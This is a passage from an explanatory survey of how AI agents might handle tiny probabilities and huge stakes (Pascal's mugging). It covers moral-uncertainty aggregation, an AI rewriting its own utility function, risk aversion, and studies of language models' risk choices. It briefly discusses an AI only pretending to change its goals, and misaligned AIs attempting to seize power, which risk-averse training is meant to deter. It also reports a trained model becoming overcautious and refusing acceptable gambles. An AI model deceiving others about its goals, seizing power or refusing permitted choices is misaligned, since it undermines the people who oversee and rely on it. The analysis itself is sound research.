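| | Utilitarian score (99%) | Duty-based score (1%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right, following a theory it almost entirely rejects. Szabo and colleagues prove that this can happen with any set of theories and any set of actions. For any credence above zero, there is a further theory that the agent could hold with at most that credence and that would by itself determine how the actions rank. The new theory only needs large enough gaps between its scores.

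The proof assumes that all the theories' scores are on one scale. If the robot instead rescaled the scores so that both theories had the same amount at stake in the choice, the utilitarian theory would win by 99 to 1. Szabo and colleagues object that rescaling would misrepresent some theories, because high stakes are part of their content, as with the absolute ban on torture in international law.

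In a constructed example of a choice the three rules could change, an agent must decide whether to keep a pointless promise to someone who has died. Keeping it wastes a little effort, which counts as a loss of 1 on nearly every view of value the agent takes seriously. But the agent has a credence of 0.001 in a view on which keeping it is worth 10,000. The expected gain is 0.001 × 10,000 − 0.999 × 1, or about 9, so the agent keeps the promise.

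With a threshold of 0.002, the agent drops the hypothesis and saves the effort. Now suppose the agent has 5 per cent credence in the view that promises to the dead are sacred, but the view comes in 50 versions that differ over the exceptions they allow. Each version has a credence of 0.001, so the agent drops all 50 and ignores a view it thinks has a 1-in-20 chance of being right. It could group the versions together, since they agree about this promise, but they may disagree about the next promise.

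A leverage penalty makes no difference, because the hypothesis contains no claim about how many people the agent can affect. Stakes-sensitive scepticism also has little evidence to support it here, because there is no record of high-stakes moral theories turning out to be false comparable to the bad record of strangers who promise fortunes. The agent could still reasonably distrust someone who invents a moral theory to get the agent to do something.

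Szabo and colleagues propose two other methods. In one, the agent sets aside the most extreme scores at each end, up to a fixed share of its total credence, and averages the rest. In the other, it uses the median score, weighted by credence. The table applies these methods to the promise, where a positive number means that the agent keeps it:

| Method | One hypothesis at 0.1% | Fifty versions at 0.1% each |
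|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness | 9 | 499 |
| Threshold of 0.2% for each hypothesis | −1 | −1 |
| Leverage penalty | 9 | 499 |
| Average after removing 0.2% from each end | −1 | 479 |
| Median | −1 | −1 |

Removing a share of the total credence gives the most sensible answers, because splitting a view into versions does not make it disappear. But any view with more credence than the agent removes can still determine the agent's choices if its stakes are high enough. Using the median prevents this completely, but if one theory has more than half the credence, the agent always follows it and ignores the others, however high the stakes are under them. Szabo and colleagues think moderate trimming is likely to be the best compromise.

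### Changing one's own utility function

An agent that can rewrite itself might not need a designer to protect it from Pascal's mugging. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, suggest that an advanced AI might change its own utility function to make itself immune. (The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.) They imagine an AI that cares only about paperclips. A stranger claims to control the universe and threatens to destroy all paperclips unless the AI hands over a few resources. The AI will comply even if it gives the threat a probability of only 1 in 10¹², so it might prefer to turn itself into an agent that would refuse.

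An AI would normally make such a change only if it expected to do better by its present utility function. For that to happen, other agents must be able to see the change, at least in part, and treat the AI differently because of it. An AI far more powerful than everyone around it would have no reason to make the change. Others may also suspect a trick, since the AI would gain most by only pretending to change.

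The idea can help only to a limited extent, because any change the AI makes to itself must do better by its present utility function. Suppose the stranger threatens to destroy 10²⁰ paperclips unless the AI gives up 1,000. If the chance that the threat is genuine is 1 in 10¹², refusing loses 10⁸ paperclips in expectation. The AI should make itself immune to such threats only if this would make genuine ones about 100,000 times rarer, unless its willingness to give in would otherwise attract a great many liars. A larger threat would require an even better deterrent. For the same reason, an AI with unbounded utility would usually reject a ceiling on its utility, so a designer who wants one should build it in from the start.

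Deterrence also doesn't help with enormous stakes that nobody controls, such as when a speculative theory of physics implies that vast numbers of paperclips are at risk. An AI immune to offers would turn away genuine benefactors as well as frauds, which would be a loss by the standards of its present utility function.

Miller and colleagues add that blackmail is hard to define. If two agents must agree on how to split $100 or both get nothing, one who refuses to settle for less than $80 seems close to a blackmailer, but one who insists on $50 seems reasonable. So does a barista who won't hand over a coffee until the customer pays. An agent that refused to give in to threats would also need to tell them from warnings. An engineer who says that a dam will burst unless someone pays for repairs is asking for money to prevent a disaster, and the mugger claims to be doing the same.

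An agent that ignores small probabilities may have its own reason to change that rule. It loses half a cent in the money pump described earlier only because it cannot commit to going through with the coin toss. A designer therefore cannot assume that an agent able to rewrite itself will keep its original rule.

### Aversion to risk

Research on risk in AI systems mostly concerns risk aversion. A risk-averse agent prefers a good chance of a modest reward to a smaller chance of a better one, but it need not ignore small probabilities. Forethought recommends training AIs to be averse to risk with their own resources, so that misaligned ones would prefer reliable payment to an attempt to seize power. Its main example is an agent that values wealth of w dollars at 1 − e^(−0.01w). This function rises towards a ceiling of 1, so the agent would rather have a 51 per cent chance of $394 than a 50 per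 cent chance of controlling the universe.

The table compares this agent with one that maximises expected money and with another that does the same after ignoring all probabilities below 1 in 10,000:

| Choice | Maximises expected money | Ignores small probabilities | Risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 for sure, or a 50% chance of $100 | Gambles | Gambles | Takes the $40 |
| $5 for sure, or a 1-in-10¹⁶ chance of $10¹⁸ | Gambles | Takes the $5 | Takes the $5 |
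| Pay $5, or face a 1-in-10¹⁶ chance of losing $4,000 | Faces the risk | Faces the risk | Pays |

The last row follows from the shape of the function, which levels off for gains but falls more and more steeply for losses. The risk-averse agent would pay up to about $320 to escape that tiny chance of losing $4,000, if it had that much to lose. It is therefore safe from a mugger who offers it money but extremely vulnerable to one who threatens its savings. A less risk-averse agent has the same weakness at higher stakes. Risk aversion about money also need not affect how the agent values lives, so it offers no protection from a mugger who threatens to kill people.

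### Tests on language models

Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, tested whether five language models fit prospect theory, in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described people taking more risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. Newer models have since overtaken all five. The models made 2,550 decisions, each a choice between half a point for sure, a 50 per cent chance of one point, and a 25 per cent chance of two, which all have the same expected value. Payne set the decisions in different stories and described each as a chance to gain something or as a way to limit a loss.

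| Story | Chose the safe option when gaining | Chose the safe option when losing |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 88.8% | 8.0% |
| Border dispute | 67.5% | 25.2% |
| Maritime crisis | 54.6% | 24.2% |
| Business merger | 62.4% | 65.6% |
| Trade route | 82.1% | 88.0% |
| Career change | 41.6% | 87.2% |

The models chose as prospect theory predicts in the game and the two military crises, showed little effect in the merger and trade stories, and did the opposite when choosing a career. When Payne presented the same choices to two of the models as pure mathematics, they were indifferent every time. A developer who used abstract gambles to train a model to ignore small probabilities could not assume that it would also ignore them when a stranger told it a story.

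Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to train the attitude that Forethought recommends. They wrote twelve versions of a description of a risk-averse character with the same utility function, using statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". For two sizes of Google's Gemma and two of Alibaba's Qwen, they then used a copy of the model with the description in its prompt to teach a copy without it. The training used 960 open-ended situations, none of which was a choice between two options with stated probabilities.

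In one test question, the model has $70,000 in the bank and chooses between an 86 per cent chance of gaining $28,000 and a 78 per cent chance of gaining $890,000. If the gamble fails, it loses everything. The risk-averse answer is the smaller prize, because it carries a 14 per cent chance of ruin rather than 22 per cent.

After training on most of the descriptions, the Gemma models behaved much like their teachers, while the Qwen models improved less. When the researchers changed the form of the questions, the best versions of the two Qwen models gave the risk-averse answer 90 and 95 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for Qwen models trained directly on the original question format. For Gemma, the directly trained models did as well or better. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious and refused gambles that the target character would accept. All four models became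 more inclined to prefer immediate rewards, which was an unintended effect.

Dhoot and colleagues also found that the trained models agreed somewhat less often with evidential decision theory. They think this suits a risk-averse agent. If the agent treated its choice as evidence of what many copies facing independent gambles would choose, it would expect the results to average out and might become almost neutral to risk. But the same reasoning could lead copies to notice a danger that they create together, so training it away might make them worse at meeting the demand about copies.

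*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single model to follow whatever level of risk aversion the user sets. It measures performance by the average of the worst outcomes, for example the worst 5 per cent. This is nearly the reverse of ignoring small probabilities, because a rare disaster within that 5 per cent gets twenty times its usual weight. But a disaster that never occurs in the training samples has no effect on what the model learns.

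These experiments do not show how a language model would respond to Pascal's mugger. The lowest chance of a reward in Payne's study was 25 per cent. Some of Dhoot and colleagues' questions involve astronomical sums, but their sample questions about money and computing time contain no probability below 1 per cent. Bostrom's Pascal faced odds of 1 in 10¹⁶, and there seems to be no published test of how language models choose at anything like those odds. A model might refuse the mugger only because the story and the expected answer were in its training data, so a better test would use unfamiliar situations, hold the odds fixed at one in a billion or less, and see whether the model's choices change as the stakes rise.
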